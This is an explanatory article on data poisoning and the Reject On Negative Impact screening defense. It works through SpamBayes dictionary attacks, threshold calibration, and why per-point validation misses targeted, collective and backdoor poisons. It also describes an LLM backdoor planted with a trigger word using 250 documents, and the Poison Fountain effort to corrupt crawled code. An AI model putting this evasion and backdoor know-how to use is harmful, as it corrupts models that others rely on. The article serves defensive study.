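# Reject-on-Negative-Impact and Validation-Based Screening of Training Data, and How Attackers Evade It

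## Data poisoning and the idea of testing each training point

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In one family of defenses, the defender trains the model with and without a new example, compares the two versions on held-out data, and discards the example if it hurts performance too much. The best known of these defenses is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) introduced for a spam filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

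### How a classifier learns, and who supplies its examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Its developers do not write the sorting rule by hand. They collect examples with known labels, and a learning algorithm looks for the rule that makes the least costly errors on them, often with a penalty for complicated rules. SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, learns by counting words. For each word it computes a raw spam score:

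score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

Here S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. If the training set has 1,000 emails of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 10 spam messages and 90 legitimate ones, its score is 0.10, which suggests legitimate mail. The filter moves the scores of rare words slightly toward a preset value, then combines the most informative words of a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

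Suppose somebody sends this inbox a hundred spam emails that all contain "invoice", and the owner retrains the filter on them. The word's score rises from 0.10 to about 0.53. The filter now overestimates how strongly the word indicates spam, even though nobody has broken into the system or mislabelled any emails. Most learning methods assume that the training data and the data the model will meet later come from the same distribution. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption. An attacker who writes part of the training data can break it at will.

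Spam changes, so a filter that never retrains falls behind, but retraining on new mail can bring in an attacker's messages. Nelson and colleagues imagined an organization that retrains every week or so on everyone's incoming mail. If it uses all the mail, the attacker's messages are included automatically. If staff label a training set by hand, the messages are included as spam. Even an organization that retrains only on the filter's mistakes is exposed, because the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Spammers have tried to corrupt Gmail's training data on a large scale by a different route, reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts to skew the Gmail classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018.

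Malware detection is vulnerable in the same way. Anyone can submit files to the platforms where security companies share samples, and the labels often come from anti-virus signatures or other outside methods. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case on one such platform, VirusTotal, in which someone used a code-mutation tool to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. The variants did not always run, but they still received the label of the original family. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this case with the Gmail attempts and with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and went offline within a day. In each case, the attackers relied on the developers' practice of updating the model on fresh input.

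Language models give attackers an even wider opening, because their developers gather text from across the public web. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages, so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Few organizations can avoid outside data entirely. Gathering and labelling examples is slow and expensive, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, so many developers take data from sources they cannot vouch for.

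### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

A poisoned point is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. Researchers sort poisoning attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse on inputs in general. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of common words, so that a spam filter retrained on it associates ordinary vocabulary with spam. An attacker who used a word list drawn from Usenet newsgroups and controlled only 1% of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. Most users would then switch the filter off, and the spammer's advertisements would get through.

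In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the output on one input or a small group of inputs without affecting the rest. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go unread. The contractor sends the victim spam emails containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees, so that the filter blocks the bid when it arrives. The attacker doesn't need to know the bid word for word. In their experiments with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time.

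A backdoor is a hidden behavior, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one in language models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and then random gibberish. The trained models produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with two British institutes, reported that 250 such documents were enough for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and Anthropic left open whether more harmful behaviors would be as easy to plant. Other attackers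 may attempt more harmful behaviors. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine.

Barreno and colleagues place these kinds of attack on a spectrum from those that affect one input to those that affect all inputs. An attack on every email from a single company would fall between the two ends. NIST uses "availability poisoning" for the indiscriminate kind, whereas Barreno and colleagues reserve "availability" for attacks that block legitimate inputs, however few. By their definition, the attack on the rival's bid is also an availability attack.

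### Judging a point by what it does to the model

Indiscriminate attacks are the easiest to notice. They cause a large fall in accuracy and similar measures, so NIST considers them usually detectable by ordinary monitoring. Bursztein advised developers to build a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content, and to launch no new classifier that fails on it. This is sound practice, but by the time a classifier fails the check, the poisoned points are already in the training data, and developers cannot tell from a poor overall score which of several thousand new examples caused it.

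Screening each point moves the same check forward to the moment when an example arrives. The defender needs a base set B, which is training data usually assumed clean, and a validation set V, which is labelled data that the defender holds out of training (Barreno and colleagues call it the quiz set). A candidate point z is an example that the defender has yet to accept or reject. Let A(S) stand for the performance on V of a model trained on the set S, with higher numbers better. The marginal impact of z is the change in performance when z joins the base set, and the rule is:

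Δ(z) = A(B ∪ {z}) − A(B), and the defender rejects z if Δ(z) < −τ

The rejection threshold τ is the largest drop in validation accuracy the defender will accept from adding a point. Suppose that a filter trained on the base set classifies 95 of 100 validation emails correctly, and that τ is 0.05. If adding one candidate email lowers the count to 88, its marginal impact is −0.07 and the defender rejects it. If the count falls only to 93, the defender keeps the email. A threshold of zero would be too strict, because a legitimate email can also cause one or two borderline emails to be misclassified. The defender would then make many false rejections, meaning rejections of good examples.

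Δ(z) is related to the leave-one-out effect in statistics, which is the change in a model when one data point is left out. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes RONI as a measurement of leave-one-out effects on subsets of the data.

The more common way to clean a training set is to look for unusual points. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes how these outlier filters work. One computes the average position of each class and discards the points farthest from their own class's average, perhaps the most distant 5%. Another discards points that lie far from their nearest neighbors. A third trains a model on all the data and discards the points that the model fits worst. All of these filters are based on the idea that a poisoned point resembling clean data cannot change the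 model much, so an effective poison should stand out.

Koh and colleagues showed that this reasoning fails against an attacker who plans for it. A few poisoned points placed close together become one another's nearest neighbors, so each looks normal. An attacker can also include the filter's limits as constraints when searching for poisoned points, so that every point found passes. With the filters in place, their attacks raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% using 3% poisoned data. Outlier filters can also remove honest examples that are unusual, such as a first message from a foreign client, which may be unlike anything else in the inbox but still worth learning from.

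The impact rule accepts or rejects a training example by the harm it does, however ordinary or strange it looks. Even an outlier filter that trains a model measures how well the model fits the point, whereas marginal impact measures how well the model handles other data once the point is included. The literature often blurs this distinction. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), a study of poisoning in regression, describes RONI as an attempt to identify outliers. NIST groups it with methods based on the insight that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones, and misnames it "Region of Non-Interest". The grouping makes some sense, since both kinds of defense remove points before training, but an attacker has to evade them differently. Nelson and colleagues conceded that an attacker could adjust the dictionary emails to get past a filter on message size or word distribution. Such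 disguise doesn't help against the impact rule. The attacker has to reduce the measured damage itself, and a poisoned point that does no damage would seem useless to the attacker.

That is the attraction of the idea. The catch is in the word "measured".

### What the rule takes for granted

The argument holds only under four assumptions, which the following sections test.

1. The base set is clean. Marginal impact is a change from a starting point, and a starting point that is already bad leaves little room for further loss. If dictionary emails have already taught a filter to call nearly all legitimate mail spam, one more such email will hardly move its score, and the rule will accept it. Barreno and colleagues drew their base sets and validation sets from one initial inbox, so contamination there would reach both. Clean data can be hard to come by. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*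 (2018), researchers who considered it unrealistic to assume a clean holdout set tried a variant of RONI without one, which tightens the permitted loss in steps.

2. The validation set is representative of the inputs that the model will meet. This is the stationarity assumption again, now applied to the test itself. A validation set of office email gives almost no information about how a candidate point affects newsletters. It can also mislead in the other direction. Barreno and colleagues warned that when users label a new type of spam correctly, the screen may refuse it, because the new spam may be unlike earlier spam and closer to some of the legitimate mail. And the set may have faults of its own: *Manipulating Machine Learning* notes that a sampled validation set may itself contain outliers.

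3. The harm shows on that set. For the dictionary attack it does, since the attack damages legitimate email of every sort. The rival's bid is another matter. It is a single future message, it is not in the validation set, and nothing in the set need resemble it. A backdoor is harder still to see, because the model behaves normally on every input without the trigger, and the defender does not know what the trigger is. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* raises the same doubt about data-cleaning methods that expect corrupt data to affect test performance, an expectation that may fail when the corruption is deliberate.

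4. The harm shows one point at a time. What the defender cares about is the collective effect, meaning the effect of all the accepted points trained on together, and this need not equal the sum of their marginal impacts. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* gives this as the reason why RONI fails against targeted attacks: no single poisoned point need cause a significant drop. The gibberish backdoor makes the gap plain. In Anthropic's account, 100 poisoned documents were too few to backdoor any of the models reliably, while 250 worked at every size. So even a defender who had guessed the trigger and put it in the validation set could have tested those 250 documents singly against a clean base set and found nothing wrong with any of them.

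## The RONI procedure and its test on the SpamBayes filter

Testing emails one at a time works best against the dictionary attack, because a single attack email does visible harm to a small, clean inbox. This harm comes from how SpamBayes treats words it has rarely seen.

### How SpamBayes scores words and messages

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, which can be words, parts of web addresses, pieces of the header or other strings of characters. It records whether a token occurs in an email, but not how often. "Word" below means any such token, and "ham" is the field's name for legitimate email.

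The raw score compares how often a word turns up in spam with how often it turns up in ham. With small counts it is unreliable. A word that has appeared in one spam email and no ham gets a raw score of 1, the highest possible, on the evidence of a single message. SpamBayes therefore mixes each raw score with a neutral value:

smoothed score = (k × x + n × raw score) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of training emails that contain the word, x is the neutral value, called the prior, and k is the prior strength. By default x is 0.5 and k is 1, so the prior counts as much as one email. Smoothing hardly changes the score of a word seen in a hundred emails, but it moves the score of a word seen in one email halfway to 0.5.

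Smoothing also prevents an easy attack. The filter multiplies the scores of a message's words together, as Nelson (2010) explains in the doctoral thesis *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. Without smoothing, a word that the victim had received only in ham would score 0, so a spammer could get a message delivered by including it.

To classify a message, the filter discards the words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps at most 150 of the rest, those farthest from 0.5. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling several independent statistical tests:

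spam evidence = 1 − F(−2 × Σ ln q)

ham evidence = 1 − F(−2 × Σ ln(1 − q))

message score = (spam evidence + 1 − ham evidence) / 2

The sums run over the smoothed scores q of the words used. F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of words used. When most of the words have high scores, the spam evidence is close to 1, the ham evidence is close to 0, and the message score is close to 1.

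Suppose an inbox holds 50 ham and 50 spam emails, and its owner trains the filter on a dictionary email as spam. Before that, a word that had appeared in one ham email and no spam had a raw score of 0 and a smoothed score of (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, which counted as evidence of ham. Afterward, the word has appeared in one of 50 ham emails and one of 51 spam emails. Its raw score is 50 / (50 + 51), or about 0.495, and its smoothed score is (0.5 + 2 × 0.495) / 3, or about 0.50, so the filter ignores it. Training on a second dictionary email would raise the smoothed score to 0.62 and make the word evidence of spam.

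How far a score moves depends on how often the word had appeared before:

| Earlier appearances in the 100 emails | Score before | After one dictionary email | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1 ham, 0 spam | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 20 ham, 0 spam | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Suppose the victim receives a legitimate email whose only informative words are ten of the middle kind. Before the attack, its message score would have been about 0.06, well under the 0.15 limit for ham. After a single dictionary email, all ten words fall into the ignored band, the message score is 0.5, and the filter marks the message "unsure". Real emails usually also contain some common words, which weaken the effect.

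### The dictionary attack

Nelson derives the attack by asking which email, once the victim has trained on it as spam, would most raise the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. Two properties of the filter give an approximate answer. Raising a word's score generally does not lower the score of a message that contains it, and adding a word to the attack email does not affect the scores of the other words in it. Every extra word therefore helps the attacker or does nothing, so the ideal attack email contains every word the victim could receive.

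Researchers can only simulate such an email, so a real attacker has to choose a word list. The filter's scores for rare words are the easiest to change, but those words are the least likely to appear in the victim's next message. Nelson compared the simulated ideal with three lists: the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and the 90,000 and 25,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet postings. The attacker controlled the body of each email but not its header, which came from a real spam message.

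With 101 attack emails added to an inbox of 10,000, the filter misclassified 96% of ham under the ideal attack, 37% under the longer Usenet list, 19% under the shorter one and 18% under Aspell. The shorter Usenet list, with 25,000 words, did as much damage as the Aspell dictionary, which is almost four times as long, because Usenet postings contain the slang and misspellings that people actually write.

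The attack emails are very long, so the usual summary of these results, that 1% of the training messages can disable the filter, understates the attacker's effort. At 2% of the messages, the Aspell attack contains seven times as many words as the whole original training set. An obvious countermeasure is to refuse very long emails, and a limit of 5,000 tokens would have rejected fewer than 1% of the ham messages in Nelson's data. But the compilers of that data had removed many attachments, so real mail may run longer, and an attacker can split the dictionary across many shorter emails.

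The idea predates 2008. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the evidence on attacks against word-counting filters and distinguished attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to make the filter block good mail. A 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd described an attack of the second kind, which added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Stern and colleagues proposed ignoring common words or moving their scores toward 0.5, which would take away the words that an attacker can guess. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning of this kind was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

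It is less clear whether spammers ever used the attack. Justin Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, read the work of Nelson and colleagues soon after it came out. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) remarked that the attack was very similar to the earlier one and that no spammers seemed to have used it in the four years between. Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message, and thought RONI might be worth implementing against the untargeted form of the attack. Nelson, however, reprints four messages from 2006 to 2010 that look suspiciously like attacks on a colleague's filter. They consist of strings of unrelated words ("brocade crown bethought chimney"), and at least one has no advertisement. There were too few of them to poison a large commercial filter.

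The possible targets included filters other than SpamBayes, which had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the same experiments, lists the spam filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird, the learning component of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter as using the same algorithm. The damage from an attack would depend on what else each filter uses; SpamAssassin, for instance, also applies hand-written rules.

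### The first version, 2008

Nelson credits the preliminary version of RONI to Udam Saini's 2008 master's thesis. Saini studied two defenses, and both appear in the 2008 paper that Saini wrote with Nelson and others.

The other defense left the attack emails in the training set and moved the filter's cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so they might still be separable at a higher cut-off. In a preliminary experiment, this stopped the filter from labelling any ham as spam. But when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox, almost all real spam landed in "unsure", where the user would have had to sort it by hand.

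RONI removes the attack emails instead. To find one candidate's marginal impact, Nelson and colleagues randomly drew a base set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the mail already available for training. They measured how adding the candidate to the base set changed the number of errors on the validation set, and averaged this change over five independent draws.

A base set of only 20 emails makes the candidate's effect visible. Suppose a word appears in half of all ham and in no spam. In a base set of 10 ham and 10 spam emails, one dictionary email raises the word's score from 0.08 to 0.20. In an inbox of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam, the score would stay below 0.001. SpamBayes also suits this comparison because it trains by counting. The order of the emails doesn't affect the filter, so any change in the errors comes from the candidate.

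The experiment tested 120 ordinary spam emails and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. On average, every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Half of the mail was spam, so a validation set held about 25 ham messages, and these reductions were roughly 27% and 18% of that number. Any cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 would have rejected every attack email and accepted every ordinary spam email.

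The separation is clean, but three features of the experiment limit what one can infer from it. The most harmful of the ordinary spam emails still made the filter lose almost a fifth of its ham, so the test is noisy, as one would expect with so little training data. All the ordinary candidates were spam, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often RONI would refuse a legitimate email. And the researchers could see the gap because they had both groups in front of them, whereas a defender who has never received a dictionary email has to set the rejection threshold from the behavior of ordinary mail alone.

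### The refined version, 2010

Nelson's thesis gives a rule for screening training data, and Barreno and colleagues published the same procedure in a journal that year. The defender has an initial inbox and a separate set of candidate messages. In the experiments, the inbox held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam.

1. Set aside a calibration set from the initial inbox, chosen at random: 25 ham and 25 spam emails.
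2. From the remaining 950 messages, draw three pairs of sets. Each pair has a base set of 100 messages and a validation set of 100 others. Different pairs may share messages.
3. For each pair, measure the candidate's marginal impact as two separate numbers: the change in the number of ham messages classified correctly, and the change in the number of spam messages classified correctly. Average each over the three pairs.
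4. Put every email in the calibration set through step 3 as if it were a candidate. Compute the median and the standard deviation of the 50 ham changes, and do the same for the 50 spam changes.
5. Reject the candidate if either of its changes lies more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

In symbols, with m for the median and σ for the standard deviation, the defender rejects z if

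Δham(z) < m_ham − 3σ_ham or Δspam(z) < m_spam − 3σ_spam

Suppose the calibration emails change the number of correctly classified ham messages by a median of 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The cut-off for ham is then −4.5. RONI keeps a candidate that reduces this number by 4 on average and rejects one that reduces it by 5.

With calibration, RONI rejects an email only if it does much more harm than ordinary mail does. The threshold therefore depends on the filter and the inbox. If ordinary emails cause large swings, as they did with the 20-message base sets, the standard deviation is large and the threshold is looser. The rule also depends on a clean initial inbox, because a few attack emails in the calibration set would barely shift the median but would inflate the standard deviation and let more harmful emails through.

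The separate checks on ham and spam matter too, because a dictionary attack improves the filter's performance on spam. After training on the attack emails, the filter treats nearly every message as suspicious, including real spam it previously marked "unsure". In Nelson's experiments with 1% attack email, the Aspell list cut the share of ham classified correctly from 97% to 66% and raised the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 98%. In an inbox that is half spam, overall accuracy falls only from 88.5% to 82%, so a screen based on overall accuracy would detect a drop of 6.5 points when accuracy on ham had fallen by 31.

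### Results with and without an attack

Nelson drew the emails from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages built around Enron's archived email. He used 20-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, and ran the screen five times in each fold.

RONI rejected every dictionary email from the ideal attack, the Aspell list and the Usenet list. Each email shifted the results by more than five standard deviations from the calibration median. The table gives the percentage of test messages that received each label, for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages. In the attack rows, dictionary emails make up 1% of the inbox.

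| Training data | True class | Labelled ham | Labelled spam | Labelled unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no screen | Ham | 97 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| | Spam | 2.6 | 80 | 18 |
| Ideal attack, no screen | Ham | 4.6 | 83 | 12 |
| | Spam | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Aspell attack, no screen | Ham | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| | Spam | 0.0 | 98 | 1.6 |
| Usenet attack, no screen | Ham | 47 | 24 | 29 |
| | Spam | 0.0 | 99 | 0.9 |
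| Any of these, after RONI | Ham | 95 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| | Spam | 2.0 | 87 | 11 |

The last two rows apply to all three attacks and to the inbox with no attack, because RONI removed every attack email and left the same ordinary mail in each case. In the unscreened rows, the "unsure" column deserves as much attention as the "spam" column. Under the Usenet attack, the filter sent 24% of ham to the spam folder and marked another 29% unsure, which Nelson considers nearly as bad. A user who keeps a separate folder for unsure mail has to search it for lost messages.

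The dictionary attack made the filter useless, and RONI restored it to nearly normal performance. However, nobody had designed the attack emails to get past RONI, and each carried its entire word list, which is the easiest version to catch. RONI did much worse against the focused attack, which targets a single future email such as a rival's bid.

Even without an attack, the screen rejected an average of 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the spam when Nelson ran it on 1,000 ordinary emails. If the changes followed a bell curve, only about one email in 740 would fall below the cut-off of three standard deviations under the mean, and even with two checks the false rejections would stay under 0.3%. The actual rate was around ten times as high, probably because a small share of ordinary emails, such as long messages full of rare words, affect the filter far more than the rest do. A calibration set of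 50 emails is also too small to contain many of these unusual messages, so it can underestimate the normal spread.

The effect of the false rejections on the filter is harder to judge. Nelson trained one filter on all 1,000 emails and another on only those that passed the screen. With screening, the share of ham classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, while the share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%. (The starting figure for ham is 97% in the thesis's table and 98% in its text, and Barreno and colleagues also give both.) Nelson found this interesting because discarding honest training data ought to hurt the filter, and suggested that some ordinary emails confuse it more than they help, perhaps because they resemble attack emails.

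That may be right, but the two changes also fit a simpler explanation, that the second filter is slightly more likely to call any message spam. Some ham moved from "ham" to "unsure", and some spam moved from "unsure" to "spam". Overall accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91%, but most users would still see a drawback, because losing a legitimate email matters more than receiving a stray advertisement. The number of legitimate emails that did not go straight to the inbox roughly doubled, from about 25 to about 49 in every 1,000.

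### How NIST's taxonomy describes the method

Many readers will first meet RONI in NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which describes it as a method that examines each sample and excludes it from training if adding it decreases the model's accuracy. This description gets the name wrong and leaves out the rejection threshold, the averaging over several draws, and the separate checks on ham and spam. Read literally, it sets the threshold at zero, so any loss of accuracy leads to rejection.

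These omissions would change the results. The 2010 version allows for normal variation in the effect of ordinary messages, and it still wrongly rejected about 3% of them.

NIST also misclassifies the SpamBayes attack as white-box, a setting where the attacker knows the training algorithm, the training data and the model. Nelson and colleagues relied on knowledge of the algorithm to work out why long word lists are effective, but a spammer needs only a word list in the victim's language and some assurance that the victim will train on the emails. The spammer can carry out the attack without seeing the victim's inbox or the trained filter.

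## How the validation set and the threshold decide what is caught

Most poisoned points do less damage than a dictionary email, and some legitimate points do nearly as much. How well the screen separates the two depends on the size of the validation set, the stability of training, the rejection threshold and the cleanliness of the data used for the comparison.

### The smallest harm a validation set can show

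In Nelson's refined procedure, each validation set holds 100 messages, about 50 of them ham. If the classification of one ham message changes from "ham" to "unsure", the share of ham classified correctly falls by about two percentage points, the smallest change a single set can show. Averaging over three sets reduces this minimum to about two thirds of a point.

The screen can detect a harm smaller than the step only by chance. Suppose training on a candidate point would make the filter lose 1% of future ham. A validation set of 50 ham messages has a 61% chance of containing no affected messages. Three separate sets, with 150 ham messages in total, still have a 22% chance of containing none, and that chance rises to 86% if the harm is 0.1%. A defender needs about 3/p ham messages, where p is the share affected, for a 95% chance of including at least one affected message. This is 300 messages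 for a harm of 1% and 3,000 for a harm of 0.1%.

A defender can detect harm with fewer validation messages by using a smaller base training set, such as the 20-message samples used by Nelson and colleagues. Suppose one poisoned email makes a filter trained on n messages misclassify an additional 5/n of ham. At n = 100 the loss is 5%, and 60 ham messages give a 95% chance of catching at least one of these errors. At n = 10,000 the loss is 0.05%, and the defender needs 6,000 ham messages for the same chance.

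Shrinking the base set magnifies the effect of every added point, whether honest or poisoned. This makes the effects easier to detect when validation accuracy changes in coarse steps, but it does little to separate poison from ordinary mail. A very small base set may also fail to produce a working model. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tried RONI on Drebin, a collection of 123,453 Android apps described by 545,333 features, and the screen often ran out of time before it could build training subsets that predicted correctly. This is probably because only 4.5% of the apps are malicious, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four or five malicious apps.

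Rare classes limit the validation set in the same way. A thousand apps drawn at random from Drebin would include about 45 malicious ones, and a single changed verdict among them would move the detection rate by more than two percentage points. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *SAGE*, a defense that compares each training image with a small set of expert-checked examples. The spread of the checked clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. This finding applies to RONI only by analogy, because SAGE judges images by similarity and not by their effect on a model, but the Drebin arithmetic is consistent with it.

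### Predictions that flip by chance

Some changes in the validation score have nothing to do with the candidate. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an accuracy figure is misleading here, because the defender tests both models on the same validation points, and any point that both models get right or both get wrong cancels out. Let b be the number of points that the model classifies correctly before the candidate joins and wrongly afterward, and let c be the number that change the other way. With n validation points, the marginal impact is

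Δ = (c − b) / n

If each point has a probability p_b of changing for the worse and p_c of changing for the better, independently of the others, then

variance of Δ = [p_b + p_c − (p_c − p_b)²] / n

When losses and gains roughly balance, the standard error is close to √(f/n), where f = p_b + p_c is the share of predictions that flip, whatever the models' error rates. If the defender tested two 90%-accurate models on separate sets of 1,000 points, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. On one shared set of the same size, the standard error is 0.32 points if 1% of predictions flip and 0.10 points if 0.1% flip.

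SpamBayes trains by counting, so no flips occur when no candidate is added, and the only uncertainty is whether the sampled messages resemble the rest of the mail.

Neural networks lack this property. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce models that disagree on some inputs even when their overall accuracy is the same. These disagreements are counted in b and c along with any effect of the candidate. Suppose that two runs disagree on 2% of 10,000 validation images, with gains and losses equally likely. The 200 flips give the difference between the scores a standard deviation of about 14 images. If a poisoned point causes five extra errors, a single pair of runs cannot reliably reveal it. To bring the standard deviation down to a third of the true effect, the defender would have to average over 72 pairs of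 training runs for that one candidate. Using the same random seed for both runs helps less than one might expect, because the extra example changes the batches and small differences tend to grow during training.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* measures this instability indirectly. In one experiment, the attacker knew everything about the victim's image classifier, trained a copy, and added poisoned images to make the classifier mislabel one chosen image. The attack succeeded in 78% of attempts on the attacker's copy, 74% on the victim's model and 70% on both. About 12% of attempts therefore had different outcomes on two models trained from the same information. The paper attributes the discrepancy to nondeterminism in the software, which changed the order in which the network processed the examples. The attacker had deliberately pushed the chosen images toward the boundary between two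 classes, so an ordinary validation image would change class much less often. But a single training point is also most likely to affect images near that boundary.

### Where to put the threshold

A stricter threshold catches more poisoned points but also rejects more honest data. The size of this trade-off depends on how large the harm of a poisoned point is relative to σ, the standard deviation of honest points' marginal impacts. The table is calculated by assuming that the impacts of honest points follow a bell curve centered on zero, and that those of poisoned points follow a curve of the same width centered on a loss of 4σ or 2σ.

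| Reject if the loss exceeds | Honest points refused | Poison caught, average loss 4σ | Poison caught, average loss 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2.3% | 98% | 50% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 84% | 16% |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 50% | 2% |

The cut-off of three standard deviations that Nelson used looks like a good compromise against the stronger poison, but no row in the table is satisfactory against the weaker one. Real mail also doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, and in Nelson's test the same cut-off refused about 3% of honest messages. If 10 of the next 1,000 emails are dictionary emails and the screen catches them all, it will also refuse about 30 honest emails, so three quarters of the emails it discards will be honest.

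Part of that 3% may come from the coarse steps in which loss is measured on the validation sets. Suppose that 45 of the 50 calibration emails change no predictions, and that each of the other five makes the filter misclassify one more ham message in one of the three validation sets, an average change of −0.33. The standard deviation is then 0.1 and the cut-off is −0.3, so the screen rejects any candidate that causes a single such error. In this case the rule does not allow for the normal variation among the calibration emails, because it would reject a tenth of them.

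The defender could instead discard a fixed share of the data, such as the 5% of each class with the worst marginal impact, much as the outlier filters that Koh and colleagues attacked discard the worst outliers. The defender would know in advance how many points would be lost, but would lose them even when nobody is attacking. An attacker who supplied 8% of a class would also be certain to get some points through.

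False rejections do more harm when data are scarce. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* also tested a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, using 4,140 vulnerabilities, only 268 of which had known exploits. A variant of RONI called tRONI, which measures a point's effect on one known misclassified input, reversed 40% of the wrong predictions that successful attacks had caused, but the predictor's overall performance fell to 67% of its original level. Losing a few dozen positive examples harms this predictor much more than losing 3% of its training mail harms a spam filter.

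### Where the clean data come from

All these calculations assume that the base, validation and calibration sets are clean. Other defenses also need clean data, and someone has to check each example. Han and colleagues report that some need 100 examples, others 1,000, and one called De-Pois a fifth of the training set, which is 10,000 images on a standard benchmark.

Checking by hand may not work either. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared human inspectors with automated tools at picking clean images out of poisoned data. People were good at spotting images with wrong labels, though they still missed many. When the attacker left the labels correct and altered the images only slightly, people did little better than random choice. According to Han and colleagues, the 48 professional annotators in that test missed more than 86% of such poisons.

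A defender who draws a "clean" set from an untrusted source without effective checks is relying on luck, and the odds depend on the rate of poisoning:

| Poisoned share of the source | 100 examples, all clean | 1,000 examples, all clean | 10,000 examples, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Han and colleagues argue that sets of the size existing defenses assume are likely to be contaminated. That is true when 1% of the source is poisoned, but it overstates the risk from a threat they cite from earlier work, in which an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. At that rate, a random set of 1,000 images would be clean about 90% of the time.

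The damage from a slip can be severe. Zeng and colleagues took five defenses that rely on a clean set and put poisoned examples into it:

| Defense and purpose | Poisoned examples in the "clean" set | Measure | With a clean set | With the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (random guessing: 50%) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
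| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The frequency detector did far worse than random deletion, which would have removed half of the poisons. In the table, only I-BAU's contamination was below 1%, and MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy with a fifth of its set mislabelled. The results are therefore more uneven than both papers' summaries, which describe a collapse with less than 1% of the set poisoned.

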